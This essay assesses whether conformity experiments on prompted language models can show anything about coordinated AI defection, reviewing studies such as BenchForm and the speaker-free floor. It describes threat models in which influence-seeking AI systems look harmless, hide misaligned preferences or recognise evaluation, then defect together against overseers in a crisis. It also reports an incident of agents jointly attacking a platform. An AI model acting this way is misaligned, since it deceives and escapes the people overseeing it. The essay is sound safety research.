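# What conformity experiments with prompted AI agents can and cannot show about coordinated AI defection

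## Conformity experiments, coordinated defection and the argument that links them

A conformity experiment tests whether someone gives up a correct answer after hearing a group give a wrong one. Psychologists have run such experiments on people since the 1950s. More recently, computer scientists have run them on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in text (the prompt) and produce text in reply. Like people, the models often switch to the group's answer.

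People who study the risks of advanced AI worry about an event that loosely resembles conformity, in which many AI systems, by then doing much of the work of companies and governments, together stop following the people who oversee them. In the strict form of this event, called coordinated defection, the systems stop at about the same time, each partly because it expects the others to. Nobody can safely stage this. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about loss of control in general, which becomes fully observable only after people can no longer reliably contain the system or shut it down. Researchers therefore rely on small, safe experiments that might bear on the real event. Conformity experiments are cheap and plentiful, but whether they can stand in for coordinated defection depends on an argument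 that is seldom stated in full.

### Asch's line experiment

Solomon Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, described the experiment on which the other conformity experiments are based. The experimenter showed two cards to a group of seven to nine male college students in a classroom. One card had a single line. The other had three lines, one the same length as the single line and two that differed from it by at least three quarters of an inch. Each student in turn said aloud which of the three matched. All but one of the students were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials these confederates named the same wrong line, and the one real subject, who sat near the end of the row, answered after hearing most of them.

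People doing this task alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. When the rest of the group gave a wrong answer, Asch's 123 subjects agreed with it in 36.8 per cent of their choices. Subjects varied widely. About a quarter never agreed with the group's errors, while some did so nearly every time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment and found a similar error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when they offered money for correct answers.

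Asch also varied the size of the group and whether it was unanimous. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Beyond three the error rate barely changed, even with 15 opponents. When one other person answered truthfully, subjects made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. Past the first few opponents, then, subjects responded less to the number of people against them than to whether anyone else disagreed with the majority.

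He interviewed every subject afterwards, and their reasons differed. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, which means following others because they may know better, from normative conformity, which means following others to gain acceptance or avoid disapproval. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. When subjects can answer in secret, normative conformity should weaken because nobody is there to disapprove, while informational conformity should persist. For this reason, *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (2018) treats comparing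 public with private answers as a coherent way to estimate how much each kind contributes.

### The experiment as a prompt

To run Asch's experiment on a language model, a researcher writes the whole scene down. An invented example:

> You are Participant 6 in a study of line lengths. The standard line is 10 cm long. Line A is 8 cm, line B is 10 cm and line C is 13 cm. Which line matches the standard? Participants 1 to 5 all chose C. Reply with one letter.

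Participants 1 to 5 are scripted peers, fictional agents whose answers the experimenter wrote into the prompt. The model that receives the prompt is a prompted agent, because its role, peers and situation all come from text the experimenter supplied.

Most studies use exam questions in place of lines. The procedure of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, is typical. They first put each factual question to the model with no group present and keep only the questions that it answers correctly. Call this set S. Then they ask again, placing the model last of p participants, after p − 1 scripted peers have all given the same wrong answer c. Their measure is

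conformity level = (number of questions in S to which the model now answers c) ÷ (number of questions in S).

They separately count the questions on which the model keeps its first answer. The two shares need not add up to one, because a model sometimes abandons the right answer for one that is neither its own nor the group's. In the wider sense that covers such cases, the conformity rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly alone but wrongly after seeing a group's answers.

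Asch's subjects saw the lines and heard the group, so the evidence and the pressure came through different senses. A prompted version of the experiment loses this separation because the language model receives both as words in one input. If the letter C appears five times just before the model has to produce a letter, the repetition may affect its answer whether or not the prompt attributes those answers to anyone. Researchers therefore need to measure how often a model changes a correct answer when the prompt includes an assertion of a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. This baseline rate is called the speaker-free floor, and only the part of the conformity rate above it can be due to the supposed peers.

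### What makes a system an agent

Papers in this field call the tested models "agents", a word used for very different systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reserves it for a language model that runs in a loop, planning how to make progress on a task, acting through its tools and observing the outcome. Software around the model, called the harness, turns its text into actions and feeds the results back as new text. Autonomy is how far the system can decide on and carry out actions without a person's approval.

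Under this definition, a model that names the cheapest flight when asked is not an agent. A system that searches for flights, fills in a booking form and tries another airline when it gets an error message is an agent. Its actions have consequences, it can change course when they fail, and any other agents it deals with are real programs whose messages no experimenter wrote. The model in the invented prompt above only names a letter. Reid and colleagues caution that when they write that an agent "plans" or "colludes", they are describing a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human understanding or intent. "Expects" and "defects" should be read the same way.

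### Christiano's crisis

The second part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives the fullest early description of coordinated AI defection. Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He argues that training searches through a huge number of possible policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. Some of these policies might aim to expand their own influence, and they would also score well, because doing the assigned job well is a good way to gain influence. Giving more power to systems that seem nice does not weed out these policies, because it makes seeming nice the best strategy.

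Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. One reason for comfort, he says, is that training changes policies gradually, so it may arrive at roughly the right goal before any influence-seeking policy is sophisticated enough to perform well. But he still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

In his story, little goes visibly wrong for a long time. The systems make themselves useful and look harmless, though now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. Meanwhile, society relies more and more on automation, until it could not recover if many systems failed together. Until then, the systems gained influence by behaving well. After that point, influence after a catastrophe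 is worth more to them than staying on good terms with existing institutions.

Christiano thinks the catastrophe would probably come in a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response to some local shock. Their failures enlarge the disturbance and expose more systems to conditions unlike those of their training, so those systems fail too. Frightened people make things worse. For Christiano, this differs from an ordinary accident because it leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people can probably no longer get rid of. He also warns that any precise vision of catastrophe is necessarily highly unlikely, so the details deserve less weight than the mechanism.

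### Coordinated defection and correlated failure

Christiano calls the event from which society could not recover a "correlated automation failure". In the cascade he describes, some systems stop cooperating because it no longer serves their goals, while others merely break under unfamiliar conditions. Neither kind has to take into account what other systems will do.

Correlated failure, in the narrower sense used here, means that many systems fail together through a shared cause, such as the same weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour) or the same input, without influencing one another. A thousand copies of one trading program fail this way if they all sell after reading the same false news item. They influence one another if each waits to sell until it sees enough of the others selling. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction for wrong answers. Agents may agree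 on an error because they share a model and therefore its blind spots, or because each one moves towards an apparent consensus. They cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The models did not need to see each other's replies for this to happen, so agreement alone is poor evidence of influence.

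Conformity experiments can bear only on coordinated defection, because agents in a correlated failure aren't responding to each other. In practice, one could try to tell the two apart by cutting the channels through which agents observe each other and checking whether the joint behaviour stops. This test is less reliable when the agents are copies of a single model, because each copy might predict the others from its own dispositions without exchanging messages. Their behaviour would then be coordinated but look like a common fault.

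Three more terms come from the social science of revolutions. An agent's threshold is the share of others who must act before it acts. A cascade is a sequence in which each agent's switch brings further agents past their thresholds. Preference falsification means expressing a preference in public that differs from the one held in private. Timur Kuran used it in 1989 to explain why governments that look secure can fall without warning. *Would we see it coming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Kuran's model and Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds to AI agents. In its simulations, some agents are misaligned from the start (their private preferences differ from what their overseers want) and hide it until enough others have stopped hiding. The number of misaligned agents stays constant while the number showing it changes. Christiano's systems wait until defection benefits them, whereas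 Kuran's dissidents wait for each other.

### The argument in four premises

Getting from a model that answers C to a population of systems that defects in a crisis requires an argument like the one below. This version is a reconstruction, because several research groups make parts of the argument but none makes all of it.

1. The experiments show agents changing their behaviour because of other agents.
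2. The disposition behind that change is the one that would drive joint defection.
3. Individual responses of this kind add up to abrupt switches by whole groups.
4. What holds for the tested models, answering prompts, holds for later autonomous systems in a crisis.

Therefore the experiments are evidence that such systems could defect together in a crisis.

The first premise is false to the extent that the speaker-free floor accounts for the effect. The second depends on the distinction between deference and strategic coordination. Deference is adopting what others say because one takes it as evidence or as an instruction, without weighing what joint action would bring. Strategic coordination is acting with others because one expects them to act too and expects the joint action to serve one's own goal. A model could defer a great deal without ever coordinating strategically, and an Asch-type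 test would not show the difference. On the third, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that Asch-type studies mainly examine how single models respond to controlled information, and leave open how successive decisions build on each other. The fourth is a claim about external validity, the extent to which a finding holds for subjects, treatments, outcomes and settings other than those studied. One threat to it is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, since a model that behaves well under test might behave differently in a real emergency.

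The experiments can provide some evidence even if the premises are uncertain. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is how many times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of models prone to joint defection would conform in Asch's test, and that 80 per cent of models not prone to it would also conform. The ratio is 90/80, or 1.125. Someone who thought a given model had a 10 per cent chance of being prone to joint defection should raise that to about 11 per cent after seeing it conform. The ratio can be close to one even when the conformity effect is large and easily repeated.

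### Who comes near the inference

Many researchers run these experiments for reasons other than coordinated defection. Zhu and colleagues, for example, worry that conformity makes groups of models give worse answers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), which includes a text version of Asch's line task, does cite as motivation the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents jointly attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But it describes the mechanisms behind conformity in language models as "poorly understood", and its conclusions concern how a peer's group identity affects a model's answers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it is not yet clear how strongly misbehaviour spread from agent to agent in that incident, and that the agents that joined in may already have been misbehaving.

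De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They report that conformity can drive populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states, and they conclude that aligning each agent does not guarantee collective safety. This sounds close to premises 2 and 3 together, but their experiment is more modest. In the main runs, 50 simulated agents each hold one of two opinions, for instance for or against immigration, or cats against dogs. One agent at a time sees a list of all the others' opinions and names the opinion it wants to support. It remembers nothing of earlier rounds, and nothing happens as a result of its choice. "Misaligned" means that the group settles on the opposite of the opinion it would have reached from an even start. The prompt contains no overseer and no instruction to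 disobey.

In a related study, groups of up to 1,000 agents converged on one of two meaningless options. Giordano De Marzo told ScienceAlert, a science news site, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

*Would we see it coming* comes closest to making the whole inference, as it concerns agents that abandon their overseers because others have. It draws on experiments in which single models concealed misaligned behaviour under pressure or when they appeared to be under evaluation. For the step from one agent to many, it offers only simulations, labelled as visual aids. The post describes its central premise, that agents hide private preferences and respond to signs that others are revealing theirs, as "not supported by existing empirics".

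## What conformity experiments on single agents measure

Most of the evidence for premise 1, that agents in these experiments change their behaviour because of other agents, comes from tests of one model at a time. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces one such test, BenchForm, and reports results for every model in every condition, so the test can be examined in detail. BenchForm's 3,299 multiple-choice questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Some can be answered by logic, such as who holds which present after a series of swaps, and others call for judgement, such as which of two sentences is sarcastic. The main results cover eleven models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and nine open models (which anyone can download) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

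### Five ways of asking the same question

The prompt places the model in a question-and-answer session with six other players, whose answers are scripted. These players all give the same answer in slightly different words, and the model answers last. Five protocols vary how the players answer the current question and how they answered earlier ones.

| Protocol | Earlier rounds shown in the prompt | Peers' answer to the current question |
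|---|---|---|
| Raw | none | no peers |
| Correct Guidance | none | right |
| Wrong Guidance | none | wrong |
| Trust | five, with the peers right each time | wrong |
| Doubt | five, with the peers wrong each time | right |

Weng and colleagues also scripted the model's own answers in the earlier rounds. In the script, the model is named "You" and gives the right answer every time. So by the last question, it has agreed with the group five times in Trust and disagreed five times in Doubt. The prompt does not indicate which earlier answers were right.

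### How the conformity rate works

For Wrong Guidance, Trust and Doubt, Weng and colleagues use the conformity rate in its wider sense, which counts any wrong answer and not only the group's:

conformity rate = (number of questions right under Raw but wrong under the protocol) ÷ (number of questions right under Raw).

If a model gets 1,000 questions right under Raw and then gets 235 of those wrong under Wrong Guidance, its conformity rate under Wrong Guidance is 23.5 per cent. That is the average Weng and colleagues report across the largest models from five series. The same five models average 31.3 per cent under Trust and 47.2 per cent under Doubt.

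This rate does not correct for lucky guesses. On a task about which of three people ends up with which object, GPT-4o alone got 34.6 per cent right, about the rate expected from guessing among three options. A model that made a new random guess each time would get about two thirds of its lucky answers wrong on a second try, even with no peers in the prompt, and the formula would count those changes as conformity.

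Conformity rates under Wrong Guidance varied widely between models. Qwen2-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, had a rate of 95.3 per cent, while Llama3.1-70B, which is ten times larger, had a rate of 9.2 per cent. Llama3.1-70B's accuracy suggests that its low rate was not a sign of independence. The next table gives the percentage of all questions that each of four models answered correctly.

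| Model | Raw | Correct Guidance | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 52.9 | 99.3 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 64.1 | 45.4 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 17.7 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 74.1 | 75.1 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 84.9 | 56.8 | 49.1 | 58.7 |

When there were no earlier rounds, Qwen2-7B repeated whatever the peers answered. Llama3.1-70B did better than it did alone when the peers were wrong and worse when they were right, so it seems to have avoided the group's answer. On one task, which asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, it scored 57.7 per cent alone, 96.7 per cent when the peers were wrong and 8.3 per cent when they were right. The peers influenced this model a great deal, mostly away from their own answers, but it looks resistant if the rate counts only changes from right to wrong under Wrong Guidance.

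### Why the highest rate does not measure yielding

The same problem is worse in the Doubt protocol, where the peers answer the last question correctly and a model that follows them gets it right. The model errs only if it abandons an answer that it would have given alone and that the whole group has just endorsed. The 47.2 per cent average, the highest of the three, therefore counts failures to follow the group.

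Weng and colleagues attribute these errors to learned doubt, meaning that the model stops trusting peers who have been wrong five times. Llama3.1-8B's results fit this account. Its conformity rate under Doubt was 91.2 per cent, and it got only 6.3 per cent of all questions right, against 53.0 per cent alone. Random guessing would have done much better, so the model must have been using the peers' answer as a sign of what to avoid. But there is also a simpler explanation. "You" disagreed with the group in all five earlier rounds of the script, and a language model may just continue the pattern. On either account, agents with this habit would tend to break up a joint action rather than join it. Estimates of how readily models follow their peers should leave out the Doubt figure.

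Errors under Trust at least go in the direction of the group, though the model could again be continuing a pattern, here the scripted agreement of "You". Llama3-70B had a conformity rate of 14.7 per cent with no earlier rounds, 33.9 per cent after one and 44.4 per cent after five. One round of agreement more than doubled the rate, which seems quick for trust to develop.

The independence rate used by Weng and colleagues is a better measure of whether a model stands by its answers. It is the share of questions right under Raw that the model also gets right under both Trust and Doubt, so a model scores badly if it always copies the group or always contradicts it. The rate mostly rises with model size. It went from 19.6 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 57.6 per cent at 72 billion in the Qwen2 series, and from 7.8 per cent at 8 billion to 56.1 per cent at 405 billion in the Llama3.1 series,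 but not in Gemma2, where the smaller model scored 29.9 per cent and the larger 28.0 per cent. Even the best model lost more than 40 per cent of its correct answers under Trust, Doubt or both.

The researchers also asked models to explain answers that they had changed. Llama3-70B replied that it had been influenced in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260. Both had changed their answers after reading the peers' replies, so the difference probably reflects how each model describes itself more than what caused the changes. The models' explanations are much weaker evidence of why they yielded than Asch's interviews were of why people did.

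### Confidence, unanimity and tone

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found some of the conditions for conformity in four model families with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models conformed less on questions they had answered more confidently alone. Across 57 school and university subjects, Llama-3-8B conformed more where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.78). When the scripted peers gave a random mixture of answers instead of the same wrong one, its accuracy hardly fell, so the group discussion alone did not cause the errors.

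Peers also had more influence when they answered in natural sentences than when they gave only the answer, and more still when they sounded confident. Hesitant peers had less influence than neutral ones on the Gemma and Llama models but more on the Mistral and Qwen models. These findings come from small models that are now two years old, and later studies have confirmed only some of them.

### Group size and unanimity with pictures

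In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) partly restored the separation between evidence and group pressure that is lost in text versions of Asch's experiment. They tested 12 open models that accept both images and text and have 3 to 34 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model saw a reference square and two other coloured squares, A and B, and had to name the one that matched the reference. It received the answers of up to ten supposed participants as text.

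The researchers used only pictures for which the model, when asked alone, gave the right answer with probability 1, which rules out lucky guesses. They also read the probability of each answer letter from the model's output instead of counting replies. The probability that the model would give the wrong answer rose with the number of peers giving it in the prompt. For some models it came close to 1, while for others it levelled off at three or four peers, as conformity did among Asch's subjects.

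To test unanimity, Bellina and colleagues mixed right answers in with the wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 32B, a mid-sized model, making one answer in five correct reduced conformity markedly, and an even split almost removed it. The same model conformed much more when the two colours were hard to tell apart (a correlation of 0.97 between difficulty and conformity). But across all 12 models, a model's confidence in the right answer made no consistent difference to conformity once the analysis took difficulty into account. This does not necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues, because their models may have been confident mainly on the easier questions.

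Models also conformed more when the prompt described their peers as scientists or judges, and less when it described them as children or chatbots. The chatbot case is the most relevant to coordinated defection, where all the peers would be AI systems.

### Who the peers are

In September 2026, Soffer and colleagues tested conformity in 12 open text models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the newest from 2025. They gave each model questions it had already answered correctly alone, drawn from nine tasks, and had seven scripted peers give the same wrong answer. With no information about who the peers were, the models adopted that answer in 13.3 per cent of trials.

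Next, the researchers added one sentence that assigned the model to Group Blue, and gave each peer an arbitrary label of Blue or Green. The models adopted the wrong answer in 16.4 per cent of trials when it came from Blue peers and in 4.2 per cent when it came from Green ones. In another version, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant in a study with other AI assistants and some humans. The model then adopted the majority's answer in 17.4 per cent of trials when the majority was AI and in 11.8 per cent when it was human. The rate for human majorities was not reliably different from the rate with no labels.

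So AI peers had extra influence here, while in the picture tasks, peers described as chatbots had less influence than those described as other participants. This is possibly because the prompt used by Soffer and colleagues gave the model and its peers a shared identity, whereas the chatbot prompt described only the peers. If so, the effect of AI peers depends on whether the prompt presents the model as one of them.

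Labels about safety had a larger effect than colours. Models adopted their peers' wrong answer in 19.6 per cent of trials when the peers carried a label such as "safety-aligned system", and in 6.2 per cent when the label described them as unaligned or unaudited. On a science question, though, the label probably works as a hint about who is reliable, so the lower figure doesn't show whether a model would refuse to join unaligned peers in something other than answering questions.

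The findings on allies match the human findings less well. In Asch's experiment, a single truthful partner removed most of the errors. When Soffer and colleagues made one of the seven peers answer correctly, the average conformity rate went from 13.3 to 14.1 per cent, which is not a reliable change. Five of the 12 models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more. The four largest conformed less, but by 3.5 percentage points at most. Weng and colleagues saw something similar under Trust, where replacing one of six wrong peers with a correct one raised the conformity rate of Llama3.1-405B from 15.3 to 29.7 per cent. The marked drop in the picture tasks comes from one model choosing between two options, so it may not generalise. Small and medium models in the September study mostly kept to the wrong answer until the correct peers came close to outnumbering the others.

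All these figures come from models that had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues asked for reasoning first, the basic conformity rate fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent and most of the effects of group labels disappeared. In BenchForm, asking the model to check its answer again lowered GPT-4o's rate under Trust from 37.9 to 11.0 per cent but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5 to 45.0. Still, an autonomous agent will usually produce some reasoning before it acts, so the answer-only figures are likely to overstate how easily its peers would sway it.

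### The same question a hundred times

None of the models discussed so far is close to the frontier of late 2026. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six much more recent ones: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They ran their trials between 13 and 19 October 2026. They asked each model every question 100 times under every condition, rather than asking many questions once each. The repetition shows how much a model's answers vary when no peers are present, which deals with the problem of chance in the BenchForm rate.

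The task was to fill in the blank in each of ten sentences. One describes a student who has revised for weeks and still has a feeling of ____ when she sees trigonometry in her exam. GPT-6 Sol wrote "dread" most often and never wrote "anxiety". The researchers then gave it a multiple-choice question with both words and two fillers. Alone, it chose "anxiety" in none of 100 trials. It chose "anxiety" in 22 trials when the prompt reported that one other participant had done so, in 66 with two participants, in 96 with five, and in 68 with ten. When the group chose "excitement" instead, the model never chose it, whatever the size of the group.

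Rajasekaran and Vasileiou measure the effect as a conformity shift,

Δₙ = sₙ − s₀,

where s₀ is the share of trials in which the model chooses the group's word alone and sₙ the share in which it does so after seeing n participants choose it. The shift was largest for words that the model had itself written in at least 5 per cent of its free answers. For these it averaged 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 with ten. At ten participants, Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest shift of the six models (33 points) and Gemini 3.8 Flash the largest (73).

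For words the model had never written, the average shift with ten participants was 30 points if the word was a near-synonym of the model's favourite, 24 if it shared part of the meaning, and zero if it had a very different meaning. Increasing the group beyond five participants added little to the shift.

These results show that current models still respond to peers' answers. But the task has no single correct answer, and "anxiety" fits the sentence about as well as "dread". A model that switches between them hasn't given up anything it knew to be true, unlike the subjects in Asch's experiment who named the wrong line. Where the group's word changed the sentence's meaning, no model's average moved by more than 2 points. Abandoning an overseer seems more like changing the meaning than swapping synonyms, but ten sentences about soup, bridges and exams can't establish how a model would treat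 it.

The researchers suggest that someone could lead a model far from its own judgement through a series of small, plausible steps. This would matter for gradual defection, but every trial began a new conversation, so they did not test it.

### What follows for premise 1

The studies support premise 1 in a narrow form. Putting other agents' supposed answers into a prompt changes the answers of models from GPT-3.5 to those of October 2026. Part of the change depends on who the peers are supposed to be, since the rate of conformity differed by a factor of four between the Blue and Green prompts, which were otherwise identical. Measuring how much of the effect would remain if the prompt named no speaker would require a separate control.

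The words "agents" and "behaviour" in the premise are harder to defend. These experiments give the model no stake in the outcome and no goal of its own that the group could help it reach or stop it from reaching. Soffer and colleagues point out that their models have no group to belong to, no reputation to protect and no penalty for standing alone, whereas even Asch's students had to face the others in the room. The model only names an option, and then the trial ends.

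The model being tested also has no real peers. Soffer and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a language model receives everything as text and cannot tell a live agent's answer from a scripted one. That argument is fair when the model sees its peers' answers once and replies once. But in a coordinated defection, each agent would have to judge what the others will do next, perhaps in response to its own move. Mary, John and the other scripted players in BenchForm make no further moves, and the model's answer cannot change what they do.

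## How much of the effect depends on the prompt

Most of the conformity prompts in the previous section add both a group and several repetitions of its answer, so the resulting rates cannot show which one influenced the model. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated them by removing the group and keeping the answer. Most of the effect remained in its tests.

### The same answer with nobody giving it

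Hu and Qu tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from science to logic puzzles. Each trial has two steps, which they call reads. In the first, the model sees the question, and the researchers record the probability of each option letter as its reply. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer. The most probable wrong letter becomes the target, so the pressure is towards the mistake the model was closest to making.

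For the second read, the researchers show the model its first answer, insert a block of text and ask the question again. They take the most probable letter each time instead of sampling one, so the result doesn't depend on chance. Their harmful revision rate, which works like BenchForm's conformity rate, is the share of answers right on the first read that are wrong on the second.

In the main conditions, the block contains six lines that all give the target answer, and only the attribution varies. In the version with no speaker, the prompt reads "The following text appeared before your final answer", followed by "The answer is X" six times. A second version attributes these lines to Person 1, Person 2 and so on. In a third, named people speak more naturally (Alice is "fairly sure"), and in a fourth, the speakers are a panel of expert professors. For comparison, other blocks give no answer,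 or give an option that the question does not have.

| What the prompt adds before the second read | Correct answers abandoned (%) |
|---|---|
| a request to double-check | 10.3 |
| six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7 |
| an option that does not exist | 15.2 |
| a wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5 |
| the same answer from numbered persons | 57.4 |
| the same answer from named, chatty peers | 66.8 |
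| the same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4 |

The models switched from 66.5 per cent of their correct answers when the prompt gave a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. This is the speaker-free floor for these models and questions. The rate hardly changed when the researchers worded each of the six lines differently (65.9 per cent), and it fell only to 60.7 per cent when they picked the wrong option at random. The rate was low for the non-existent option, so the models were not following just any text formatted like an answer.

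Lucky guesses distort BenchForm's conformity rate, but they cannot explain the floor. On the questions where models switched to a wrong answer, they gave the right answer an average probability of 0.90 before the switch and the wrong answer 0.92 after it.

Some of the 66.5 per cent does look like general disturbance, though, because inserted text seems to disrupt small models even when it supports their answer. When the six unattributed lines asserted the right answer, which the models had just given, the models still abandoned it in 25.7 per cent of cases, more often than after either a request to double-check or the neutral reminders.

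Hu and Qu also had two of the models answer freely, without seeing the options. The floor was 75.4 per cent, but a plain request to check the answer already changed about 49 per cent of answers, so the wrong assertion added 26.5 points. The floor therefore extends beyond multiple choice, but the wrong assertion has a smaller effect than the 75.4 per cent suggests.

### Subtracting the floor

Suppose the models begin with 100 correct answers. On average they lose 10.3 when the prompt only asks them to check, 66.5 when it asserts a wrong answer with no speaker and 79.4 when an expert panel asserts it. The part due to the speaker is

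source increment = revision rate with the speaker − revision rate without the speaker.

This difference is 12.9 answers for the experts (79.4 − 66.5), 0.3 for the named, chatty peers, and −9.1 for the numbered persons. With the expert panel, 69.1 more answers are lost than with a plain request to check, but 56.2 of these, or about four fifths, would have been lost without any expert.

This subtraction may understate how persuasive the experts are, because it assumes that the two effects add. The bare assertion had already overturned 66.5 of every 100 answers, which left only 33.5 for the experts to overturn, and they overturned at least 12.9 of those, more than a third. The problem is worst for models that abandon the most answers with no speaker. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 91.8 per cent of its correct answers that way, so adding a speaker could raise the figure by at most 8.2 points.

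A second assumption is that the two prompts differ only in the speaker. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed how easily this fails. When researchers vary one thing in a prompt, such as a product's price, details the prompt leaves open may also change in the model's simulation when they should stay constant. The expert condition has a similar problem because it adds both a label and an introductory sentence. On questions where the models were less certain, the word "Expert" before each line added 1.9 points, and the introductory sentence about the panel added another 8.8.

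The bare assertion may also have an implied speaker, since somebody put it in the prompt and a model trained to be helpful may take it as a hint from the user. Such a hint could well influence the model more than the opinion of a stranger called Person 1, which would explain why numbered persons had less influence than an unattributed assertion. Hu and Qu tested this by placing the wrong answer in sources that the user does not vouch for. The models abandoned 67.7 per cent of their correct answers when the wrong answer came from a corrupted log, 74.8 per cent when it came from an unknown webpage and 80.4 per cent when it came from a retrieved reference. The rate can therefore be high even when the wrong answer does not seem to come from the user, although a log or a webpage is still a kind of source.

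The increment also depends on the model. Numbered persons raised the rate in Llama-3.1-8B from 68.6 to 77.8 per cent and in Gemma-2-9B from 42.0 to 48.5 per cent. They lowered it in the other four models, most of all in Qwen2.5-7B, where it fell from 91.8 to 60.9 per cent. Naming a peer therefore had no consistent effect across these six models, and the average of −9.1 does not show that peers generally have less influence than bare text.

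### One line repeated and several speakers

If the number of peers affects a model's answer, six people giving the same answer should sway it more than one anonymous line does. Hu and Qu tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two of the question sets. Their prompts either repeated one unattributed line or attributed each line to a different named speaker.

| Correct answers abandoned (%) | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
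|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line, no speaker | 91.6 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 74.7 |
| A different speaker for each line | 51.3 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 62.7 |

One bare line overturned more correct answers than any number of speakers tested. The rate at which speakers overturned correct answers rose by 17 points between one speaker and three, but fell at six.

Hu and Qu suggest as a working hypothesis that models treat repeated assertions as if they were independent pieces of evidence. The results for the repeated line do not fit this well, because more repetition had less effect. Their other suggestion, that one short line reads as a cue while six identical ones start to look like tampering, is more plausible. Either way, the test undermines a common reading of experiments on group size. A rising curve might reflect the number of peers, the number of times the answer appears, or both, and researchers can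 separate these only if they also test repeating the answer without adding speakers. An agent that responds to the amount of text would not have the kind of threshold that theories of revolution require, because it would not be responding to the share of others who have acted.

The fill-in-the-blank test by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggests that a repeated answer influences more recent models only if it is plausible. But the prompts always attributed the repeated word to participants, so the test does not show how much repetition alone would influence a frontier model.

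Hu and Qu's own models are much smaller, and they had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, reasoning before answering halved the conformity rate, so the floor might also be lower in models that reason. Size alone may not lower it, since among the three Qwen models the floor rose from 62.1 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 91.8 per cent at 7 billion. Each trial also inserted text only once, whereas agents that work together for hours would see many messages. The 66.5 per cent figure should not be applied to such systems, but studies of them still need to measure a floor.

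### The order and labels of the options

The layout of a prompt can favour one option even when the prompt doesn't assert an answer. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of countries, and asked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. They had drawn the sets at random, so an unbiased model would have chosen each position and each label about half the time. GPT-4 chose the option listed first in 63 per cent of cases. When the options were labelled B and C, it chose B in 74 per cent of cases. When B was also listed first and the question asked which set was closer, it chose B in 92 per cent.

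If the wrong answer is always labeled B, a model that prefers the letter B could appear to conform. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou avoided this problem by using the same 100 random orders of the options with and without the group. Brucks and Toubia recommend combining answers from a full set of prompts that balances order, labels and wording. When they took the majority answer across 32 such prompts, the bias disappeared in GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Telling the models that the order was random did not help.

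They conclude that "there is no such thing as a neutral prompt". But balancing the order and labels of the options would not remove the part of the effect that appears even without any speakers, because the prompt would still contain a wrong answer, so removing that part requires a separate control.

Small changes in prompt format have overturned conclusions in research on models' moral judgements. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* re-examined tests in which models choose between two outcomes of an accident. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' choices, and the paper concludes that earlier claims about their moral judgements do not hold.

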